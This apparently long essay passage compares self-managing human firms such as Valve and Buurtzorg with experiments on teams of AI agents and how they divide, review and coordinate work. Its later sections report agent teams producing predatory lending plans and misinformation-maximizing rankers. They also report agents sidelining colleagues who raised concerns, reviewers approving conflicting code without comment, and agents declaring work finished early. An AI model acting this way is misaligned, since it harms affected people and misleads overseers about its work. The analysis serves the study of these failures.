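Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart as lasting actors with coherent goals. Owners can't foresee everything their agents will do, so penalties for owners alone would not prevent enough harm. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Only actions carrying the company's digital certificate would bind it, and the agent in charge could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect those in charge to protect the A-corp's assets, share control only with agents that have the same goals, and avoid acts that would lead to damages.

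Evidence from agents with their own money is not encouraging on this point, since Claudius had a balance to protect and still gave away its stock. Arbel and colleagues also argue that badly run A-corps would go broke and leave the careful ones in business. That may be true in the long run, but creditors of the failed A-corps could lose money. If an A-corp with $5,000 breaks a contract and costs a supplier $50,000, the supplier loses $45,000 unless an insurer or the human owner has to cover the rest. Under the proposal, owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but it leaves open what happens when they could not have prevented it.

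Agreements between agents inside a single firm don't need a new kind of legal person. If the route-planning agent breaks its promise to the sorting centre's agent, the parcel company bears the loss whichever agent is at fault, and neither agent can compensate the other. The company can still use the written agreement to find out which agent to correct, but an employee has to be responsible for that.

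## Coordinating work when nobody assigns it

Written roles define which person or agent is responsible for existing work, but somebody still has to choose what to start next. If no manager or coordinator does, the units' choices can clash. Suppose the parcel company has ten problems and ten teams, and each team picks a problem at random, without knowing the others' picks. The chance that all ten teams pass over a particular problem is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, three or four problems get no team, while two or three get more than one. Real teams don't choose at random, and they will do worse than this if they all prefer the same interesting problems and better if they can see each other's choices.

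Free choice can also lead a company to start more projects than it finishes. Suppose six developers have six projects, and each project takes twelve months of one person's work. If all six work on one project at a time, they finish one every two months, so they will have finished four if everyone loses interest after eight months. If each starts a different project, they will have finished none by then. This example ignores the time people spend coordinating on a shared project, which can be considerable.

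### Choosing projects at Valve

The game maker Valve (2012) explained in a handbook for new employees how its staff choose their own projects. Employees vote for a project by joining it, and a project whose value people can see should attract staff easily. Desks have wheels so that employees can move when they change projects.

The organization researchers Phanish Puranam and Dorthe Håkonsson described Valve in a 2015 article and asked their colleagues how to interpret it. *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection* (Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien, 2021) cites that article as evidence that Valve's staff first pick a project and then pick a task within it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the staff ratify a project together by joining it, and nobody has the job of comparing all the projects first. *Valve's Way* (2015), a reply by Foss and Dobrajska, questions whether Valve is a new blueprint for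 organizations and suggests that managers' authority may be becoming more important.

Current and former Valve employees described two of these problems, unfinished projects and neglected work, to the video channel People Make Games. PC Gamer's *Valve's unusual corporate structure causes its problems, report suggests* summarizes the interviews. Valve would almost certainly have released more games, though not necessarily better ones, if developers could not leave projects so easily. Unpleasant work, including firing people, does not get done until someone volunteers. PC Gamer's writer thought nobody would choose to join a project to clean up hate speech on the forums of Steam, Valve's large online game shop.

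PC Gamer's *At least 5 Half-Life projects were cancelled before Alyx, including Half-Life 3* reports that Valve dropped at least five games in its most famous series before releasing *Half-Life: Alyx* in 2020. But studios with managers cancel games too, and Steam earns so much that Valve doesn't need to finish any particular game. Valve's slow output may therefore owe as much to its wealth as to its structure.

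Pay also influences what people choose to work on. Valve's staff rank each other every year, and the ranking affects their salaries. One former employee said that people took on riskier projects early in the year and returned to better-known ones as the review approached, because colleagues remembered recent work best.

Some people at Valve also still had more power than others. Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware developer whom Valve fired in 2013, compared the company to a high school where popular kids had acquired power, according to Two Average Gamers. The teaching case *Managing Innovation without Managers* concludes that the lack of a formal hierarchy created a strong social one. Valve's president, Gabe Newell, seems to have made the final decision on which games Steam would sell, and one former employee told People Make Games that Newell had "railroaded" the team. These accounts come from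 a few people, some with reason to be unhappy. But they fit Aghion and Tirole's distinction, since a person can have real authority over projects without the formal right to assign them.

Valve did finish a large project, *Half-Life: Alyx*. Rock Paper Shotgun describes an "intervention" among staff that led to it. The designer Robin Walker said they had "to collectively admit we were wrong" to assume that people would be happiest working on whatever they personally wanted most. A small team started in February 2016 and built a prototype. Other employees played it, understood what the team was trying to do and began to join, until about 80 people were working on the game. Nobody had to assign them, because they could play the prototype before deciding whether to join.

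Other companies have stopped letting staff choose their projects. GitHub, a software company, praised the approach for years, then abruptly adopted a much more traditional structure. At Oticon, nobody tracked how much time staff gave to each project.

### Four ways for agents to divide a task

In human companies, it is hard to separate the effect of visible work from everything else, but an experimenter can rerun the same team of AI agents and change only the rules for dividing the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) did this in more than 25,000 runs, using eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. A typical task was to plan a company's move to a stricter computer security system. The paper gives detailed results for four protocols, which are sets of rules for who acts when and what each agent can see.

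| Protocol | How agents divide the work | What an agent sees before choosing | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work at the same time | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, and each picks a role or sits out | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then all decide at once | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
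| Shared | All agents decide at once | A record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In the pilot, each team had eight agents running on a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Another model rated the results from one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, so totals could range from 4 to 16. Teams that chose roles in a fixed order averaged 11.6 points, teams with a coordinator about 10.2, and fully autonomous teams about 8.

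The sequential protocol also outperformed the coordinator with stronger models. In teams of 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, a gain of 14%. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, two models that anyone can download, the gain was about 12%.

Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is more reliable information than intentions, old records or somebody else's plan. Suppose two agents are improving how the parcel company handles returns, and both announce that they will work on refunds. Each sees the clash and switches to return labels, so they clash again. If they act in order, the second agent can read what the first has written about refunds. It may find that the first left out parcels that arrive broken, and add that part. The announcement would not have shown this gap, even if the first agent had done exactly what it announced.

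But her comparison between the sequential protocol and the coordinator changes two things at once. Agents in the sequential protocol choose their own roles and see earlier work, while agents under the coordinator do neither. A coordinator that assigned roles one at a time, after reading each finished piece, might do just as well, but none of the four protocols tests this. The gain is good evidence for showing agents each other's work, but weaker evidence for letting them choose their roles.

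A further test compared fixed roles with roles that agents chose freely, without the sequential protocol. Free choice raised the score slightly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered it with GLM-5, a weaker model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that only models above some level of capability benefit from organizing themselves. She suggests that models need to judge their own competence to do so, and notes that Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents only 0.8%. Two models are too few to locate such a threshold. GLM-5 also scored higher when its agents chose roles in a fixed order (0.800) than under a coordinator (0.713), so it may have needed a fixed order more than a coordinator.

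There are other reasons for caution. AI judges scored all the work and may prefer long answers, and no human evaluators checked the scores. Dochkina is the only author and invented the tasks for the experiment. The sequential protocol is also slow. If each agent needs a minute, a team of 16 takes 16 minutes, while a coordinator and 15 agents working in parallel take about two.

The most important limit for goal-setting is that Dochkina supplied the mission and every task. The agents chose their roles and whether to take part, which is execution autonomy. She recommends that people alone set the mission and values, that agents be able to propose new standards for people to approve, and that agents control only the details of coordination. Her hardest tasks came closer to a choice between goals because they involved conflicts, such as a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief competing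 for resources. The Claude teams' score under the sequential protocol fell from 0.875 to 0.594 on these tasks.

### When a manager can send work back

A manager can also control work after an agent has done it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, by Burak Agachan and two co-authors, tests this with the flat and hierarchical report-writing teams described earlier. The hierarchical team's manager could order up to two revisions per report. Both teams used the same models in the same roles and wrote a report on each of the same 43 gaming laptops.

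The flat teams' reports averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, and the hierarchical teams' reports averaged 4.62. The advantage was small but fairly consistent. The average difference within a pair was 0.42 times the standard deviation of those differences (d = 0.42). The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that its user pays for.

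Forced revision seems to explain the loss. The hierarchical teams' first drafts matched the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added about two hedging words per thousand words. "Customers dislike the fan noise" might become "Some customers may dislike the fan noise", which is safer but less useful to someone deciding whether to redesign the fan. In the 11 runs where the manager ordered no revisions, the hierarchical reports did no worse than the flat ones.

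People may not notice the difference. Two human raters compared 20 of the pairs without knowing which team had written which report. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties, which is close to chance, and they often disagreed with each other.

Agachan and colleagues sensibly recommend that a manager agent send work back only when a check has failed, for example because a section is missing. Their experiment could hardly test this, because all but one of the 86 reports gave every laptop specification correctly, so the managers had almost no factual errors to catch.

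### Teams on tasks with known answers

In some of the tests in *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a hierarchical team of agents did much better than a flat one. Seven agents in the flat team discussed a question as equals for up to three rounds. In the hierarchical team, three "executives" planned the work, a drafter and usually a reviewer carried it out, and a last layer prepared the final answer and checked its format. The table gives scores out of 100, with the flat team's score first.

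| Task | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several passages | 50 → 69 | 48 → 58 | 15 → 33 |
| Questions on one passage, some unanswerable | 29 → 63 | 31 → 63 | 28 → 45 |
| Reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 62 → 65 | 69 → 60 | 37 → 34 |

The large gains on the single-passage questions came partly from agents declining to answer when the passage did not contain the answer. The flat teams did this at most 3% of the time, and the hierarchical teams 19–37% of the time. The scoring may also have helped the hierarchy. It measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, so "Paris" gets full marks but "The capital is Paris" gets only 40%. A final layer that trims answers to the required form could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

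The hierarchical teams used 46–79% fewer tokens than the flat ones, the opposite of what Agachan and colleagues found. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the flat teams in the two experiments worked differently. Agachan's passed the work along once, whereas Wang and colleagues' held a seven-way discussion. Long discussions and repeated revisions both use many tokens, whoever is in charge.

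*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison, run at Google, of nine models on six sets of tasks. Each arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of steps. The next table shows how much better or worse teams did than a single agent on four of the six sets.

| Task | Team with a coordinator | Peers who discuss | Agents working separately |
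|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether anyone was in charge. Financial analysis splits easily, because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Making an object in Minecraft is a short chain of steps in which a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. The teams with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another look up the inventory, although any agent could have looked up both at once. These teams used up their budget on messages.

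Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. The factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by the share of tasks that failed.

In one study of models from 2025 or earlier, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Current models can do many more of these tasks alone, so fewer of the tasks should now benefit from a team.

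Differences between arrangements may also come from what the agents know. A coordinator that reads everyone's work has more information than a lone agent and could do better for that reason alone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to remove this advantage by giving five arrangements the same model, tools and prompt template, with no web search, and asking them to forecast 100 real events. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no arrangement reliably better than any other. The sample is too small to rule out modest differences, but the result does not support the idea that hierarchy itself gives a large advantage.

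### Large teams of coding agents

These experiments used mostly short tasks. Software developers have run much larger teams of agents for days or weeks. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, began with agents of equal status. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how the agents claimed tasks in a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two could change it at once. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

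Cursor then let agents edit the file without locks and rejected any edit based on an outdated version. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. This resembles the neglect of work at Valve, although the agents, unlike Valve's employees, had no pay at stake.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes Cursor's several attempts to add a hierarchy. A system that planned everything in advance had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then had one agent both plan and supervise, but it stopped at random and declared the work finished too early. In the design that lasted, one planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to other planners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then reports in writing what it did and any concerns. Cursor also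 tried an agent that checked and combined all the workers' output, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, though not to the standard of finished software.

The duplication moved up to the planners, because two of them could unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared this system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and time limit. Cursor graded them with a test suite that the agents didn't know about, and the results with Grok 4.5 were extremely different.

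| Measure | Earlier system | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Clashes between agents' edits | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for the same language | 9 |
| Most clashes in a single file | 7,771 | 47 |

The earlier system also saved changes about 70 times as often, so judging the two systems by activity would have favored the worse one. Cursor stopped that run early, but with other models the earlier system finished, though it wrote far more code than the redesigned one. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both systems eventually passed every test, the earlier one with 64,305 lines of code and the redesigned one with 9,908.

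The redesigned system still had planners, but it made their decisions visible. Planners had to make sure that the same question was not decided in two parts of the project. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and code that depended on a decision linked to it. If two documents disagreed, another agent merged them, and the links showed which code had to change. A neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. The agents also kept a short guide of surprising discoveries, given to every new agent at the start.

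Lin compares this to stigmergy, the way termites coordinate by changing their surroundings instead of communicating directly. How well the method works depends on what the agents are writing. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that code-merging software works well for code because most edits affect only a few lines. When Chroma's agents used it for a shared knowledge base, where they constantly reorganized and retracted passages, it discarded more finished work than any other method Chroma tried.

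Cursor and Chroma both sell products for agents, and neither ran a controlled experiment on authority. Cursor kept adjusting its agents' prompts while testing different structures, and its July redesign changed many things at once. Both companies' accounts are most useful for showing how teams of agents fail. Large teams have also done practical work since then. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of a version of Fable 5 wrote most of a new version of the software tool Bun, more than a million lines in 11 days, for about $165,000.

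A team without planners can succeed too. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents with no coordinator wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the software forced the second to choose again. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system.

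The agents coordinated largely through tests. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. The team got stuck when it tried to compile the kernel, which was in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, so different agents could look for bugs in different files.

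Even this team did not choose all its own work. Agents often duplicated existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to remove the duplicates. He assigned others to documentation and code quality, which no failing test would have led an agent to work on.

### Which work suits which arrangement

Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchies do well on tasks where a manager can check the answer and badly where it can only give an opinion. The single-passage questions fit this, because a reviewer can look for the answer in the text. But checkable results don't fully explain when hierarchies do better. Every task in Kim and colleagues' table had a known right answer, yet peers beat the coordinator on three of the four. The murder mysteries had right answers too, and flat teams won with two of the three models. Experimenters can use an answer key to grade the work, but a reviewer agent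 that can't see the key can't use it. Carlini's agents could run his tests themselves, and the tests helped them work without a manager.

Whether the parts of the work depend on each other seems to matter at least as much. Together, the two conditions account for most of the results.

| Type of work | Arrangement with the best support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate items, each with its own test | Equals who claim items | Carlini |
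| A large project with connected parts | Planners, with a shared record of decisions | Lin |
| A short chain of steps | One agent | Kim and colleagues |
| Answers that a reviewer can check against a text | A reviewer with the power to reject | Wang and colleagues |
| Open-ended plans and reports | Agents in a fixed order who see finished work, with no forced revision | Dochkina; Agachan and colleagues |

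The last row is closest to choosing goals, because a depot's agent can't run a test to learn whether it should have worked on breakages instead of speed, and its choice may affect other depots. The parcel company could let its depots' agents choose in turn, each seeing the goals and first results of the agents before it, and have one planner make any decision that several depots share. None of these experiments tried this with goals, and a fixed order favours whoever goes first. If the first agent commits the whole $100,000 budget to faster vans, the other agents can see that choice but have no money left to prevent breakages.

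## Shared purpose and correction by peers

People and agents who can see each other's work still need to object when it is wrong. In most firms, managers do this. Lee and Edmondson note that managers' authority helps keep people accountable when nobody can specify the work completely in advance. A firm without managers can instead hire people who already share its goals, train them further, and rely on them to correct each other.

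The management scholar William Ouchi explained in 1979 when a firm should rely on shared purpose. If a firm can measure results, it can pay for them, as Haier does, and if it knows which steps lead to a good result, it can supervise those steps. A research laboratory can often do neither, because a failed experiment may still have been worth trying and no manual lists the steps to a discovery. For such cases Ouchi described "clan control", in which the firm selects people carefully and immerses them in its values until it can trust their judgement. Choosing goals presents the same difficulty, because a depot can't test whether a different goal would have been better.

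### Teams that were stricter than their supervisors

James Barker, a communication researcher, watched clan control develop at ISE Communications, a small American circuit-board maker that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988. *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes how senior managers wrote a statement of the company's values and the teams worked out what it meant in practice. At first, members agreed on broad principles, such as shipping an order on the promised day even if they had to stay late. Then the company hired people who had not taken part in those discussions, and the teams turned their principles into rules. One team decided that anyone who came in late a third time and would not do anything about it had to leave.

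Barker concluded that these rules controlled the workers more completely than the old hierarchy had. One worker said he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him.

This should reassure an owner who fears that people without managers will stop working. But colleagues can enforce punctuality easily because everyone can see who is late. They have more trouble noticing that the team is pursuing the wrong goal, and the teams at ISE took their overall direction from the managers' statement. Barker also studied only one company, so his account shows that peer control can become very strict but not how often it does.

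### Buurtzorg's nursing teams

Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-nursing non-profit, relies on peers on a much larger scale. By 2022 it had more than 10,000 nurses in about 900 teams, but no middle managers. *Buurtzorg* (Bernstein, Sandino and colleagues, 2022), a Harvard teaching case that the company approved before publication, describes how the teams work.

Four or more nurses who want to start a Buurtzorg team must first explain to the central office how they would improve care in their area. Teams then hire and fire their own members, and split when they grow past 12. One nurse said that people who just want to go to work and come home don't fit in. Buurtzorg pays each nurse one level above her qualifications, which helps it attract staff, and any annual bonus depends on the results of the whole organization.

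Nurses learn mostly in nursing school and from colleagues. A new team gets only a two-day introduction, but one young nurse spent her first month visiting patients with colleagues, at first just watching. Three or four nurses usually share the care of each patient, so they regularly see the results of each other's work. Teams make decisions by consensus.

Nurses decide which patients to accept and how to care for them, and they can also start new projects. One nurse set up a club where 42 mostly older people meet every week to exercise and talk. She was free to choose this goal, but she couldn't make other teams adopt it, and most of the teams she told weren't interested.

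Colleagues don't take over everything managers used to do. Buurtzorg has about 50 office staff who handle billing, leases and similar work, and all teams must use the same patient-record software. The central office sets budgets and requires nurses to spend at least 62% of their hours on patient care. Twenty-two coaches advise the teams and can see how productive each team and nurse is. They can't give orders, and a team may send them away, but one coach described her job as guiding teams back when they leave Buurtzorg's framework.

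Correction by colleagues can be slow. During the pandemic, one nurse said COVID-19 was not real and refused to wear protective equipment. Her colleagues had to deal with this themselves, and she did not leave for more than a year. A manager might have stopped her from visiting patients within days, though some managers are also slow to act.

### What the care costs

The best independent evidence on Buurtzorg is a study by the consulting firm KPMG, which the Dutch health ministry summarized for parliament in *Kwaliteit van zorg* (Ministerie van VWS, 2015). KPMG compared Buurtzorg with about 600 home-care providers and adjusted the costs for how much care their clients needed. Buurtzorg sat on the committee that oversaw the study, but so did four insurers and the healthcare regulator.

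Clients rated Buurtzorg highly. It ranked third in the country for the quality of its staff, tenth for how they treated clients and 35th for physical care. Its costs are harder to interpret.

| Average per client per year | Buurtzorg | Average for home-care providers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of home care | 108 | 168 |
| Cost of home care | €6,428 | €7,995 |
| Later cost of family doctors and hospitals | €7,787 | €5,187 |
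| Later cost of long-term care | €2,029 | €2,510 |
| Total, as reported | €15,357 | €15,856 |

Buurtzorg's home care cost about 20% less than average despite a higher hourly rate, because its nurses needed far fewer hours. But its clients' later medical costs were 50% higher. The reported total is 3% below average, but the three costs in the table add up to 3.5% above average. The safest conclusion is that Buurtzorg's total cost was about average.

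The higher medical costs could be a spillover, with some patients ending up in hospital because nurses visited them less. The teams would then look efficient while the hospitals bore the cost. But Buurtzorg's patients may also have been sicker in ways the adjustment missed, or its nurses may have spotted problems sooner and sent people to a doctor. The ministry had no explanation and asked for one. Nurses are unlikely to find the answer by checking each other's work, because it lies in hospital records. In 2022 one of Buurtzorg's likely future leaders was still suggesting that the organization could learn more by tracking whether patients went to hospital.

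The comparison can't isolate the effect of self-management either, because Buurtzorg was taking part in a government experiment that let its nurses assess how much care each client needed. This could have reduced hours in an ordinary organization too.

### When colleagues agree on the wrong thing

Peers enforce what the group considers normal, which may differ from what the owners or the law require. Dutch insurers do not pay for services provided after a patient has died. If a grieving family was not ready to discuss the patient's care on the day of death, a Buurtzorg nurse could meet them later and give the insurer the earlier date. Bernstein and colleagues report that this was acceptable within Buurtzorg. Many people would sympathize with the nurse, but the record is false, and because her colleagues agreed with her, they would not report her.

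A more serious case occurred at AES, an American power company that ran its plants with few supervisors and named integrity as one of its four shared values. In 1992 it disclosed that workers at its Shady Point plant in Oklahoma had falsified water test results sent to the environmental regulator. AES co-founder Dennis Bakke discusses the episode in his memoir, *Joy at Work*. Several workers in the same part of the plant took part, so the colleagues best placed to notice the fraud would have had to report themselves.

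A hierarchy doesn't prevent this kind of fraud. Volkswagen, a hierarchical company, cheated on emissions tests on a much larger scale. Still, the nurses and the AES workers show that a group with shared values can fail to expose a false report when the members checking it have the same reason to accept it.

### Teams of agents with the same training

Volkswagen's cheating was also one of the sources for *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether a team of AI agents follows its developer's behaviour specification, a published statement of how the developer's model should behave, as closely as one agent does. Every agent in the team ran on the same model, so the team resembled a firm that had hired only people with identical values.

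In each of the study's 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with the specification. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits and pointed out that poorer households and some minority communities brought in the most revenue. The other two were software tasks. One program had to recommend 50 news articles to maximize views, although false stories tended to attract more of them. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

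In the consulting teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the software teams, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, which needed a colleague's approval for their code. The single agent in the consulting tasks received a list of the team's roles and simulated a discussion between them, so role-playing alone shouldn't explain any difference between its results and the team's. AI graders scored each consulting proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for how well it followed the specification. Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it.

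With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, teams on average did better than single agents on the business goals but worse at following the specification. In the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for following the specification. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned very high marks and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to increase painkiller sales, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

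People who did not know which system had written each proposal found the same difference. They rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from teams averaged 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist, but their agreement with the AI graders makes it unlikely that the AI scores merely reflected cautious wording.

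For example, one agent working alone on the bank's request refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed more transparent loans instead. It scored 7 for following the specification but only 2 for business value. A team proposed finding customers in postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and offering them loans designed to keep them refinancing. It scored 2.5 for following the specification and 5.5 for business value.

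Shen and colleagues chose these tasks for the conflict they contain, so the results can't be used to estimate how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. Proposals that switched to a "more ethical problem" also lost points on the business score, so a high business score and a low specification score partly measured the same choice.

### How the limits got lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that limits were lost when the work was divided, because nobody had written them into the individual tasks. Agents with broad roles raised concerns about the consulting jobs, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, completed them without objecting. A forecast of late fees by postcode may look harmless to an agent that isn't thinking about how the bank will use it.

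In a news program written by several agents, one agent's documentation listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another agent's formula ranked articles first if they were likely to be false. The program used this formula to recommend articles to readers, though it would have made more sense for a fact-checker's reading list. False stories made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a program written by a single agent. This looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to spread lies, but readers would get the same false stories in either case.

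Limits can get lost when instructions pass from agent to agent. Suppose the parcel company sets five limits, and each agent that rewords them for the next has a 90% chance of keeping any one of them. After three handovers, each limit has a 73% chance of remaining, and the chance that all five remain is only about 21%. Copying the limits word for word into every sub-task would prevent this loss with little effort. But an agent that has a limit may still not realize that its part of the work will break it, so someone also has to compare the finished whole with the original instruction.

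The teams also failed to act on the concerns that some agents raised. In the consulting teams, other agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders, so the director who wrote the final proposal was less likely to receive any objection. These teams excluded agents that were trying to uphold the rules, whereas the team at Barker's factory threatened to push out people who broke them.

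Reviewers in the software teams approved work too quickly, often after only running the existing tests. One coding agent had written a fairly balanced ranking method, but when a colleague asked it to approve a script that maximized misinformation, it did so without mentioning the conflict. Agents in the consulting teams also tended to add warnings to a bad idea instead of rejecting it. The loan proposal, for instance, included a plan to document business reasons for its targeting in case regulators asked. Shen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them accommodate each other, which would be the same tendency that led Claudius to give away its stock.

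Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some flat and some hierarchical. The gap did not depend strongly on team structure, and hierarchical teams followed the specification slightly less well. Putting a manager agent in charge therefore doesn't solve the problem if the manager's job is also to satisfy the client.

### Newer models and other developers

A newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, so teamwork does not inevitably cause it. The table gives the average difference in score between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the teams scored lower.

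| Setting | Following the specification, Opus 4.1 | Following the specification, Opus 4.5 | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213, so the teams remained just as far behind. Even in consulting, some Opus 4.5 teams produced very bad proposals on two jobs, one about a car plant and the other about an election. A good average doesn't rule out an occasional proposal that no owner would accept.

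Where the gap closed, most of the teams' business advantage disappeared too. Much of the older teams' advantage seems to have come from proposals that the specification would have ruled out. If so, a company that compares a team with a single agent only by business results could choose the team for the wrong reason.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps between single agents and teams, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. The OpenAI results are less encouraging than they seem, because GPT-4.1 single agents scored about as badly as teams, so there was little for teamwork to make worse. GPT-5 mini teams often failed to send their emails in the right format and did worse than single agents on the business goals. Shen and colleagues also graded GPT models against OpenAI's own specification, and again found differences in only some scenarios. The study is good evidence that a team can behave worse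 than its members, but the models it tested are now several generations old, and current models need their own tests.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Peer correction is supposed to work because one colleague notices what another has missed. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all faults. Together they miss 12.5% of faults (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if their mistakes are independent, but 50% if their mistakes are identical, because the second and third reviewers then catch nothing the first missed.

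Real reviewers are somewhere in between. In a simple model, the reviewers either all notice or all miss each fault in some share of cases, and they judge the rest independently.

| Share of faults they judge identically | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 50% | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
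| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If reviewers each miss 50% of faults and judge half of the faults identically, going from three reviewers to ten barely helps, because together they still miss at least 25%. Adding a weaker reviewer who tends to miss different faults can help more than adding another similar one. If two identical reviewers each miss 50%, replacing one with an independent reviewer who misses 70% lowers the share that both miss from 50% to 35%.

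Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same developer were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and co-authors, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them.

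Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is different from reviewing a colleague's plan. The 60% figure also can't be entered directly in the table, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Still, it means that using models from two developers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

A team must also act on the faults its reviewers notice. Suppose three independent reviewers notice 87.5% of faults between them, but the agent writing the final plan acts on only 40% of their objections. The team then corrects 35% of the faults. For teams like those in the consulting study, requiring someone to answer each objection may help more than adding reviewers. Shen and colleagues state that simple forms of review did not close their gap, but they give no figures.

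### What training does in place of selection

Training does for AI agents part of what selection and socialization do for staff. Buurtzorg has to find each suitable nurse separately, in a country short of nurses, while a developer can give the same values to any number of copies of a model. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that the benefits of better training can carry over to a team of agents, though not on every task.

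A model's training resembles a nurse's professional education. A nurse learns how to treat patients before joining Buurtzorg, but learns how the organization works by going on visits with colleagues. Similarly, a model's developer can teach it not to help a bank exploit poor borrowers, but doesn't know whether a parcel company would rather deliver late than leave a parcel in the rain. The company has to teach the model that through prompts and records. An agent can also drift away from its instructions during a long task.

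Agents usually see less of the work than nurses do. Jos de Blok, who co-founded Buurtzorg, disliked how other Dutch providers had split care into separate tasks with a fixed time for each. At Buurtzorg, a few nurses handle everything a patient needs, so they are likely to notice if a treatment that seemed sound in theory is making the patient miserable. An agent given only a narrow sub-task doesn't have the chance to notice such problems, however good its values are.

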